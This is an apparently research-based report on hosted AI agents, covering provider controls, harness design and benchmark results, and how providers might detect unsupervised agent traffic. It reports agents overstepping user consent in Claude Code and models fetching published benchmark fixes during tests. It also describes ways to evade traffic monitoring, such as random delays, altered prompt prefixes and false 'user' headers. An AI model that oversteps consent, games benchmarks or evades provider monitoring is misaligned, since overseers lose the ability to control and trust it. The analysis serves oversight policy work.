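Convenience is the clearest benefit of hosting. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) notes that an agent in regular use needs somewhere to run its code, credentials to reach data, records of what it did and infrastructure that grows with demand. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) compares how much of this Anthropic supplies. With the Messages API, developers build the loop and everything around it. The Agent SDK provides a harness, which developers host themselves. Managed Agents provides both the harness and the hosting. In Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, the software company Sentry reports finishing its first integration in weeks instead of months.

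Anthropic and OpenAI both charge their normal token rates for hosted agents. Anthropic adds $0.08 for each hour a session is active. OpenAI charges nothing extra for the Agents API, though customers pay if they use its sandboxes. Any saving comes mostly from not having to build and maintain the infrastructure, so it could be large for a small company and negligible for one that already has the infrastructure.

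The companies also report better results. In Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, Managed Agents raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. At Ciridae, an OpenAI customer, the evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after the company moved to the Agents API, and its subagents responded four times faster.

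Both comparisons mix the effect of hosting with the effect of a better harness. Anthropic compared its service with a basic loop, and Ciridae compared OpenAI's service with its own old system. A developer with an equally good harness might get much of the same improvement, and OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex harness. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes tools the company released in April 2026 for running agents in sandboxes that developers manage themselves.

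The continuing advantage of hosting is that the provider can update the harness for each new model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, which made the resets useless. Developers who maintain their own harness have to discover such changes for themselves.

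None of these results measures how much longer an agent can work on a hosted service. A private server can also stay on for days, save its progress and restart after a crash. Hosting makes this possible for customers who don't have an engineer to build the recovery system.

### What the provider can watch and stop

Customers who let the provider run the agent loop gain convenience but give the provider more control over the session. The provider can already see the history of a loop that customers run themselves, because the basic API is stateless and the loop sends its history with every request. With hosting, the provider also knows for certain which requests belong together and can see whether a schedule started the run. More importantly, the provider can refuse to run a command that the model calls for. When customers run the loop themselves, their computer has already run the command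 before the provider sees the result.

Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes a setting called "auto", under which Anthropic's server reviews each tool call before running it. The review takes into account the agent's earlier calls and what the customer has asked for. The server runs calls it classifies as safe, pauses the session for approval when the review is inconclusive, and blocks calls it classifies as high-risk. Anthropic's example of a blocked call is a command to delete a folder of reports. The customer's program can't override a block. After a block, the agent receives an error and continues working.

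No set of tools uses "auto" by default. Anthropic's built-in tools, including the command line, run without confirmation unless the customer chooses otherwise, while tools from outside servers wait for approval. Most of the other documented controls are also in the customer's hands:

| Control on hosted agents | Who sets it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute research limit | Google | The task cannot run longer |
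| 1,000 schedules per organisation | Anthropic | The customer must ask for more |
| Approval before a tool call | Customer | The session waits for an answer |
| Review of each tool call ("auto") | Customer turns it on; Anthropic's server decides | The server blocks high-risk calls |
| Spending cap on a session | Customer | The session pauses |
| Number of subagents at once | Customer, in OpenAI's Agents API | Fewer agents work in parallel |

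The spending cap is the closest thing in Managed Agents to a limit on the length of a run. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, an Anthropic guide, that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost." The customer can set a maximum when creating a session. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the service checks total spending before each model request and pauses the session once spending reaches the cap. A request already under way can finish, so a session with a 50-cent cap might cost 53 cents.

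If the customer raises or removes the cap, the work resumes automatically. When an agent runs on a schedule, the cap applies to each run separately, so an hourly agent with a $20 cap could spend $480 a day without exceeding it. The cap protects customers from unexpected bills but does little to limit autonomous use by those who want it.

As with computer use, either a person or a program can send an approval, so even a provider that hosts the entire loop can't tell from the approval alone whether a person read the request. Anthropic's permission policies also don't cover custom tools, which run in the customer's own application.

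A customer can normally interrupt a running agent session and then archive or delete it. But some Managed Agents sessions can start workflow runs, which continue after an interruption. Anthropic's *Session operations* advises customers who want to archive such a session to wait for its runs to end or to send a message asking the agent to stop them, which works only if the agent follows the instruction.

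The documentation describes fewer cases of providers intervening on their own initiative. Anthropic's service pauses a schedule after certain unrecoverable errors, such as a missing environment. It can also withhold session content under its model policy, leaving a placeholder called a redacted block in Anthropic's *Reference*. If its automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years.

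Hosting also limits customers' privacy options. Managed Agents keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, and zero data retention is available only for a self-hosted version in which the customer stores the transcripts. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for the Agents API. According to OpenAI's *Agents API*, using one's own sandbox doesn't change this, because OpenAI still keeps the session. Customers with strict privacy rules may therefore have to run their own loop.

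Providers can also monitor loops they don't host. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including when customers call them from their own software. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. In September, Anthropic introduced an alternative for businesses that didn't want it to hold their data. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, they can keep the data in their own cloud storage, but Anthropic's systems must still be able to monitor it for misuse.

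Providers can also review individual actions when they don't host the agent loop. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, Anthropic has a classifier review actions in place of the user. A provider could go further on its hosted service by making such reviews compulsory or ending every session after an hour. Customers without engineers would probably have to accept the limit or find another host, but those with engineers could move the loop to their own servers and keep calling the same model. The provider would then be unable to stop a command before it ran.

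## What developers can rebuild when a feature is withheld

A developer who moves an agent loop to a private server can still use the provider's tool-calling interface. If the provider withdrew that too, the developer would have to parse actions from the model's ordinary text output. Researchers and hobbyists did this in 2022 and early 2023, before OpenAI offered a tool-calling interface.

### Tool loops before function calling

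*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without changing its parameters. The prompt included a few examples of how a person had solved similar problems, written as repeated lines of thought, action and observation. For questions about facts in Wikipedia, the model could write `search[entity]` to get the first five sentences of a page, `lookup[string]` to find the next sentence containing a phrase, or `finish[answer]` to stop. The surrounding program ran the tool loop, adding each result to the text as an observation.

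With ReAct, PaLM did slightly worse on one set of questions than when it reasoned without looking anything up (27.4% against 29.4% correct), but better on a fact-checking set (60.9% against 56.3%). In a text-based game and a simulated online shop, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively. *ReAct* attributes its performance to combining reasoning and acting, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test problems.

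AutoGPT relied on instructions instead of worked examples. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, and it ran on OpenAI's models. Its prompt, reproduced in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), listed 19 commands, including searching the web, writing files, running shell commands and starting other agents. The instructions required the model to reply only in JSON, a text format for structured data, with a "command" field for the command's name and arguments. AutoGPT read that field and ran the command. It also contained code to repair replies that weren't valid JSON.

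AutoGPT also had a home-made memory. Grootendorst explains in *Decoding Auto-GPT* that the program saved each step in a searchable database and put a summary of past steps into the next prompt. Hobbyists therefore had rough versions of memory and teams of agents about three years before Anthropic and OpenAI hosted them.

OpenAI introduced function calling, its interface for tool calls, on 13 June 2023. Willison described it as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced both new API fields and new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) to recognise when a function was needed and to write the call correctly. A developer can imitate the fields in a prompt, but prompting does not change the model as fine-tuning does.

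### Tool calls written as text

*MCPVerse* (2025) compares how well ten models use tools when developers describe them in the prompt instead of using the provider's interface. When each task came with only the tools it needed, most models did about equally well either way. GPT-5 completed 68.1% of tasks through the interface and 68.3% through the prompt. But Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 62.3% to 35.6%, because it often made up a tool's output instead of waiting for it. *MCPVerse* attributes this to a mismatch between the prompt's format and the one Anthropic used in training. With a much larger set of tools, five of the six models tested both ways did worse with the prompt.

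A different text format can work better than the official one. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), ten models averaged 87.5% accuracy when they chose tools in plain language, up from 69.1% with structured calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on writing short Python scripts instead. Eleven did at least as well as with structured calls. The other three, all older GPT models, lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, so their scripts failed to run. In the paper's example, the model passes its script through a general "execute" command, so the experiment replaced the list of specific tools but not the tool call itself.

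Longer exchanges seem harder to handle with prompts alone. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes a test of OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, which did better with prompts on simple tasks but much better with native function calling on tasks that took several turns. Prompt-based tool calling can also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt changed how often the small model Qwen3 8B called a tool by up to 43 percentage points on chemistry questions, but made no difference with the native interface.

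Without the interface, developers would therefore have to do extra testing for each model, and models would perform worse on some tasks until the developer found a format that worked. Capable models could still act, since mini-swe-agent already works without the interface.

### How much the harness adds

A provider might instead keep its best harness to itself, so that outside developers have to write their own. In 2024 that could have put them at a serious disadvantage. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software faults. The model fixed 11.0% of them with only a command line and a worked demonstration, and 18.0% with the researchers' own commands for searching, viewing and editing files.

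The score depended heavily on the design of the tools. The viewer showed up to 100 lines at a time, and the editor rejected changes that contained certain errors and returned an error message. When the researchers removed the edit command, the score fell to 10.3%. With a search tool that showed one result at a time, the score was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no search tool, because the model paged through every match. Yang and colleagues built all of this outside OpenAI, which shows that outside developers could build a harness and how much it could improve the results.

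Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured the benefit of improving a model after training as a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with computing power *C* and then improved matches an unimproved model trained with *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*. Most of the techniques they reviewed gave gains above 5. One agent harness gave more than 10 on a programming benchmark, though running it took about 80 times as much computation. The estimates came from other people's experiments, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. The techniques also included fine-tuning, which an outsider can't do without the model's weights or a fine-tuning service.

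More recent evidence suggests that elaborate harnesses add less to stronger models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores for GPT-4o from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-swe-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a much larger system. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that ready-made tools helped models that were weak at using the command line, while models good at it solved more tasks at lower cost with the command line alone. SWE-agent's custom commands may therefore have compensated for a weakness that newer models no longer have.

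The harness can still matter a lot. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Harnesses built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software faults, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers.

The leaderboard's team later tested Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, on CORE-Bench Hard. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code and 42% with the team's CORE-Agent. The Claude Code run also cost about half as much, $87 against $169, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. With the older Opus 4.1, though, CORE-Agent scored 51% and Claude Code 42%.

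The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have hindered a more capable model. If tuning is the reason, providers have an advantage that outside developers can't easily copy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites another gap for Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code.

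The organisation METR found no such advantage for the same model in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's "time horizon" is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Opus 4.5 did about as well in a very simple loop as in Claude Code, which came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex harness than in METR's own, more elaborate harness in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

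METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. Claude Code and Codex may do better in normal use, where people often check on the work. In METR's tests, which had no user present, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help.

### Harness swaps and reruns

An agent's performance varies from run to run, so a single run can make a harness look better or worse than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks. But when the researchers reran one model with nothing changed, its score moved by 13 points.

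Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified tasks in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding harness OpenCode. They also cut off internet access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

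Switching harnesses changed the pass-or-fail result on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Running the same harness again also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. In a separate test, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its shell, and then replaced Claude Code with a year-old release. Each time, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its normal score.

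For a developer shut out of a provider's harness, the most relevant comparisons are those between that harness and an outside one, with the same model in both. The results for Anthropic's models are as follows:

| Model | Tasks | Outside harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | CORE-Bench Hard | 51% (CORE-Agent) | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench Hard | 42% (CORE-Agent) | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard harness) | 55.4% |
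| Opus 5.5 | 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified | 82% (mini-SWE-agent) | 81%, average of three runs |
| Opus 5.5 | 391 others in SWE-bench Verified | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% |

The large gap on CORE-Bench Hard seems to come from a poor match between Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent, since METR's simple loop performed about as well as Claude Code on other long tasks. Developers can lose half the model's performance by choosing a harness carelessly, but testing several may reduce the loss to a few points.

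Some failures are also easy to fix. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for Liu and Han to run themselves. This was probably because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Raising the limit let OpenCode complete some of the tasks it had failed, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

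The choice of harness can affect cost more than it affects the number of tasks solved. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap Chinese model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but didn't solve detectably more tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also finds that the harness mainly affects cost. The open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A harness built by outside developers can be the cheaper option. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that, on a single well-defined software task, two small open-source harnesses were 5 to 28 times cheaper than widely used ones and failed less often.

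Most of this evidence comes from coding. Harnesses may matter more on websites, where the agent must find and operate controls. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one browser harness and OpenAI's models with another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well the ranking of models holds when the harness changes, and reports 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for the web benchmark Online Mind2Web. The web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

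### Skills that come from training

A harness can only organise abilities the model already has. Yao and colleagues found in 2022 that ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on smaller versions of PaLM. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model using ReAct also beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

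Davidson and colleagues describe a similar result for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks for facts, mathematics and dates. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing power used for the original training. A provider can therefore do such training with little extra computing power, but an outsider without the weights can't do it unless the provider sells fine-tuning.

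Comparing these older models with current ones doesn't show how much training for tool use and long tasks adds, because newer models also differ in size, data and general training. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness but by only 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. The variation between models reflects all the differences between them, not just their agentic training.

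Liu and Han also cite a study of models fine-tuned on runs from one harness. Those models lost as much as 29 points when moved to another harness, while base models without that fine-tuning varied far less. Training can thus tie a model's skill to a particular harness. A provider could use this to favour its own products without withdrawing any API feature, although METR's results suggest that this hadn't happened to any great extent with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

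Accurate clicking is one such skill, and Anthropic had to train Claude to do it. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how developers trained a model called SeeClick to find items on a screen from a screenshot and an instruction. That training improved the model's performance on later tasks.

Developers can get some of this skill from a second model. *SCUBA* (2025) describes systems in which a general model plans the work and a specialised one locates the buttons. These systems tend to beat single models on OSWorld. Researchers have also published some of the necessary materials. According to *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenCUA provides demonstrations, tools for processing the data and trained computer-use models.

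A developer can sometimes avoid clicking on pixels. OpenAI now supplies browser tools that give the model a page's text and a list of its controls, and these work with models that support ordinary function calling. The official computer-use interface is even easier to replace. *EnvOS* (2026) reports that the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark runs Claude through Anthropic's computer-use tool but has other models write code to move the mouse.

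Error recovery is harder to hand to a specialist. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every run agents finished on two scientific benchmarks included at least one failed tool call. Across three benchmarks, runs in which the agent corrected a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. A harness can detect a failed command, reject a broken edit or remind the model to check its work. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that adding a planning step also helped models that tended to give up too early.

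The model still has to work out what went wrong and what to try next. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, recognised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. A harness could have prompted it to start again, but could not have told it which approach would work. A second model can locate a button because that is a small, separate job, but recovering from a mistake requires understanding the whole task. A second model able to do that could probably do the task itself, so the developer would in effect be switching to another company's model.

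### Withholding an interface or withholding training

Providers have sold models without some agentic training, at least for a time. When OpenAI introduced function calling, it kept selling the March 2023 version of GPT-4 alongside the version it had fine-tuned for it. OpenAI and Google also sold computer use in specialised models before building it into their general ones. In both cases the older or more general model came first, so neither shows what would happen if a provider deliberately left agentic training out of a frontier model.

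Developers would find it much harder to make up for withheld training than for a withheld interface. They can write a substitute for a tool-calling interface in an afternoon and then improve it, but if a model has never learned to recover from errors, they would need its weights, a fine-tuning service or a different model. Withholding training would also give the provider less flexibility, because it can switch an interface on for selected customers but would have to maintain two versions of the model to give only some of them a trained skill.

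Leaving out training for agentic tasks would probably weaken human-directed use too. OpenAI's first examples of function calling included checking the weather, emailing a friend and looking up a company's top customers. Each can be a single request from a person who then reads the answer. A programmer who approves every edit still needs the model to write valid tool calls and understand why a test failed. Training a model to keep working for hours would matter less to that programmer, but it may be difficult to omit without also making the model worse at debugging.

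Clicking is the best skill to treat separately, because most conversations and much programming don't require it. Leaving it out would still affect people who watch an agent fill in a form and approve each step. Developers can also get clicking from a second model more easily than any other skill.

Withholding a tool-calling interface may reduce human-directed use more than the autonomous use it is meant to limit. The model keeps its abilities, so developers can still write their own tool calls. A team building a long-running agent has a strong reason to do this and probably employs people who can. A small company whose support assistant looks up one order at a time may not think it worth the effort.

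## Telling autonomous use from human-directed use in API traffic

Withholding a tool-calling interface affects every customer, including people who approve each step. A rule aimed only at autonomous use would not affect those people, but the provider would first have to recognise autonomous use in its traffic. The best evidence of whether a person is directing the model usually stays on the customer's machine.

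### What a request contains

Each request to the basic API contains the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the history so far, so the provider can see, for example, that the model has read files and run tests for forty steps. The provider also knows which account sent the request and when.

The provider can't see an approval screen in API traffic. A harness that waits for a click and one that runs every command immediately can send back the same result in the same format. The provider also can't see a manager who reviews the finished work before it goes out, and it may not know whether an action was real. A tool called "send payment" might move money, or it might be part of a test that returns "payment sent" without moving any.

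Even a message labelled "user" in the history may not have been written by a person. Juhwa-Lee1023 (2026), a developer who proposed a fix to the coding harness OpenCode, noted that tool results and image attachments are sent as "user" messages in all three API formats OpenCode supports. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent delegates work to another, the second receives the instruction as its user message, so the task looks fully authorised.

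The harness code that runs an agent is more informative about its autonomy than API traffic. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring autonomy by inspecting this code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, which an application maker could do but an API provider normally can't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Two products with the same model and tools can therefore have different levels of autonomy.

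### Anthropic's study of API tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Claude read each call with its instructions and history, then estimated how risky it was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved.

| Anthropic's estimates | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
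| Agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| Action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| Human involvement on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code | 87% |
| Human involvement on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler | 67% |

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic suggests two reasons why human involvement falls as tasks get harder. Approving every action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

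Claude scored risk and autonomy separately, from 1 to 10, and the two scores often diverged. Automated computer system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A rule that blocked every highly autonomous call would stop the health checks but not the laboratory agent.

The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though it acknowledges that they could miss people who review an agent's work outside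 the API. Being "involved in some way" is also a looser test than setting or approving each substantial step, so human-directed use in that stricter sense could be well below 73%.

The sample also counts tool calls rather than tasks, which gives long runs more weight. Suppose 73 people each supervise a task with one tool call, while an unattended agent makes 27 calls on one task. The agent accounts for 27% of the calls but only 1.4% of the tasks.

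In its study, Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. It also left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, to protect their privacy. These limits make the study more useful for describing ordinary use than for finding a rare, dangerous agent.

### Turn length and approval in Claude Code

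Anthropic has a much better view of Claude Code than of general API traffic because it makes the harness and can follow a session from start to finish. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

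The rise continued smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may also have come to trust the product or given it more ambitious work. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the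 most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Users who approve every step automatically but watch the screen complicate any rule for telling the two kinds of use apart. This counts as autonomous use because Claude takes many steps without waiting for approval, but the user may be able to stop it within seconds. A limit on unapproved steps would treat that user the same as someone who was asleep.

These findings come from interactive sessions in one product, used overwhelmingly for software. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the trend may be users changing a setting they had disliked from the start. The data end in early 2026, before Anthropic began hosting agents for its API customers.

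### The same tool calls with and without supervision

Suppose two programmers, Maya and Tom, each ask a coding assistant to make the same failing test pass. Maya reads and approves every tool call. Tom has turned on automatic approval and gone to lunch. The model happens to make the same calls for both:

| Tool call | Time until Maya's next request | Time until Tom's next request |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | 4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
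| Change one line of code | 15 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Run the tests, which take 40 seconds | 43 seconds | 40 seconds |

Maya's and Tom's requests contain identical text, so a classifier that reads only the text must classify them the same way and will be wrong about one of them. Timing helps with the first two calls but hardly at all with the third. If Maya lets her harness read files without asking, as many programmers would, the first difference disappears too.

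Even a fairly accurate classifier would affect many people like Maya. Suppose it flags 90% of autonomous tool calls and wrongly flags 10% of human-directed ones. If we take Anthropic's figure of 73% human-directed calls at face value, 10,000 calls would include 2,700 autonomous and 7,300 human-directed ones. The classifier would flag 2,430 autonomous calls and 730 human-directed ones, so about 23% of the flagged calls would be mistakes.

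The effect is worse if the provider ends a session at the first flag. With a 10% error rate and independent errors, a supervised session of 20 calls would have an 88% chance of ending early. Errors within a session probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but long supervised sessions would still be the most likely to end early by mistake.

Seeing a whole session helps, but it doesn't fully establish what a person has authorised. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads all the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's consent. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without agreeing to have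 its history overwritten.

A record of Maya's approvals wouldn't prove that she checked each step. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic warns that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention.

### Joining requests into sessions

To apply a rule about long runs, a provider must also know which requests belong to the same run. It knows this for sessions it hosts, but ordinary API traffic is harder to group. Anthropic reported that it had no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions, so it studied individual tool calls. Each request includes its history, but an agent may shorten that history or split the work among several subagents, each with its own history.

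Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *SMetric* that a provider can reconstruct at least some sessions afterwards. They studied two hours of traffic from two clusters at Bailian, Alibaba's model service, which ran models for a commercial coding agent. The data contained a series of hashes for each prompt instead of readable text. Each hash was a short code calculated from a block of 512 tokens, so identical blocks had identical hashes.

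Wang and colleagues linked a request to an earlier one if it came from the same account, had a turn number one higher and began with the same series of hashes. For example, a request with blocks A, B and C at turn 2 would continue one with blocks A and B at turn 1. The data also recorded whether a person or an agent had triggered each request, and agents had triggered most of them.

The method cannot link requests across compaction, because the next request no longer begins with the old text. One account may also represent a whole organisation, and Bailian's business customers send requests through proxies that hide their origin. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of matching impractical for the software that routes live requests, because it would have to keep a record of every active session. A separate monitoring system could work more slowly, but it might identify a long run only after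 the run had finished.

A developer could also defeat the matching by putting a different line at the top of every prompt. That would be expensive, because discounts for cached input also require a prompt to start with the same text as an earlier one. In Bailian's traffic, more than 80% of the input could be reused this way. An ordinary customer would have little reason to give up the discount, but someone planning a cyberattack might accept the cost.

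### Timing and volume

Agents usually reply faster than people. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap between requests was near zero for agents and 2 to 5 seconds for people using a model interactively. Extreme speed can be very strong evidence of autonomous use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who had Claude work largely on its own at "physically impossible request rates".

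Ordinary agent and human traffic is harder to tell apart by timing. *AgentReplay* (2026) notes that tool delays in real coding-agent traces are heavy-tailed, meaning a small share are very long. An agent waiting two minutes for a test suite can look like a person reading a reply. A person can also be mistaken for an agent when approving an edit with one keystroke.

Timing is also easy to disguise. A developer can add a random delay before each request with one line of code. An average delay of ten seconds adds about eight minutes to a 50-step run, which hardly matters if the agent is working overnight. The provider could still use timing to catch attackers in a hurry and agents whose developers hadn't tried to hide them.

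Token volume is harder to disguise because an agent needs the tokens to do its work. Wang and colleagues found that the top quarter of sessions accounted for more than 80% of tokens. But high volume doesn't show that nobody is supervising, and a large account may belong to a company with thousands of employees. A low threshold would flag a human user on a busy day, while a high one would miss many agents. Sessions in one of the Bailian traces averaged only 2.3 turns, compared with 33 in a set of runs by OpenAI's Codex on a coding benchmark.

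### Asking the customer to declare who started a request

A provider could instead have the customer's software label each request as started by a person or an agent. GitHub did this for billing in Copilot, its coding assistant. The `x-initiator` header determined whether Copilot charged a request to the user's premium quota or to a separate agent budget.

OpenCode set the header by checking the role of the last message. Tool results have the role "user", so OpenCode labeled many of the agent's own steps as coming from a person, and Copilot counted them against the premium quota. Juhwa-Lee1023 proposed the fix in March 2026.

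Requests without the header all counted as started by a user, according to *api-proxy* (Copilot, 2026), a code change written by GitHub's own AI agent. In agentic work, only about 7% of requests should have counted that way, so customers could pay about 14 times the expected cost.

Both were honest mistakes, and customers had a good reason to fix them because the "agent" label saved them money. If the label led to tighter limits instead, customers would have a reason to write "user" to avoid them. GitHub's system couldn't have stopped this by itself, since the customer's software wrote the header. GitHub began moving Copilot to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026, so the distinction should matter less for billing.

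### Agent identifiers

Researchers have proposed more formal labels. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. The company that deploys the agent would attach the identifier to some of the agent's outputs, possibly with an "agent card" giving more information. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as one chat session. According to that paper, the case for identifiers is strongest when AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people.

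Identifiers could also help providers connect related requests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that splits a harmful task among several subagents. The parts might look harmless separately, but a shared identifier would link them to the original agent. It could also let a provider stop that agent without closing the customer's account.

To tell agents apart in its own API traffic, a provider would need only what *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls a local identifier, which distinguishes agents within one organisation's systems. A bank dealing with agents from many companies would need a global identifier that works across the internet. Neither kind shows whether a person approved an action unless someone adds that information and the recipient has reason to trust it.

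OpenAI already uses something similar for end users. An application can send a "safety identifier" with each request, usually a hashed version of the person's username or email address. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that this lets the company block one person without blocking the whole application. The identifier is optional, and the application has to send it again in each API and session. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID instead. The identifier is for a customer's user, so it would be the same whether that user was typing or had left an agent running.

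People who want to hide an agent are the least likely to use a voluntary identifier. Services could refuse agents that lack one. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, this should work best where a service deals only with agents. It is harder on a website that also serves people and ordinary programs, because they don't have such identifiers either. Attackers could also steal a trusted agent's identifier, or use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

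### Ready-made controls and their limits

Of the twenty controls in Ansari's taxonomy, six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the evidence is trustworthy and seven restrict what the system can do. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Currently deployable | A major provider has the underlying technology in production | 15 |
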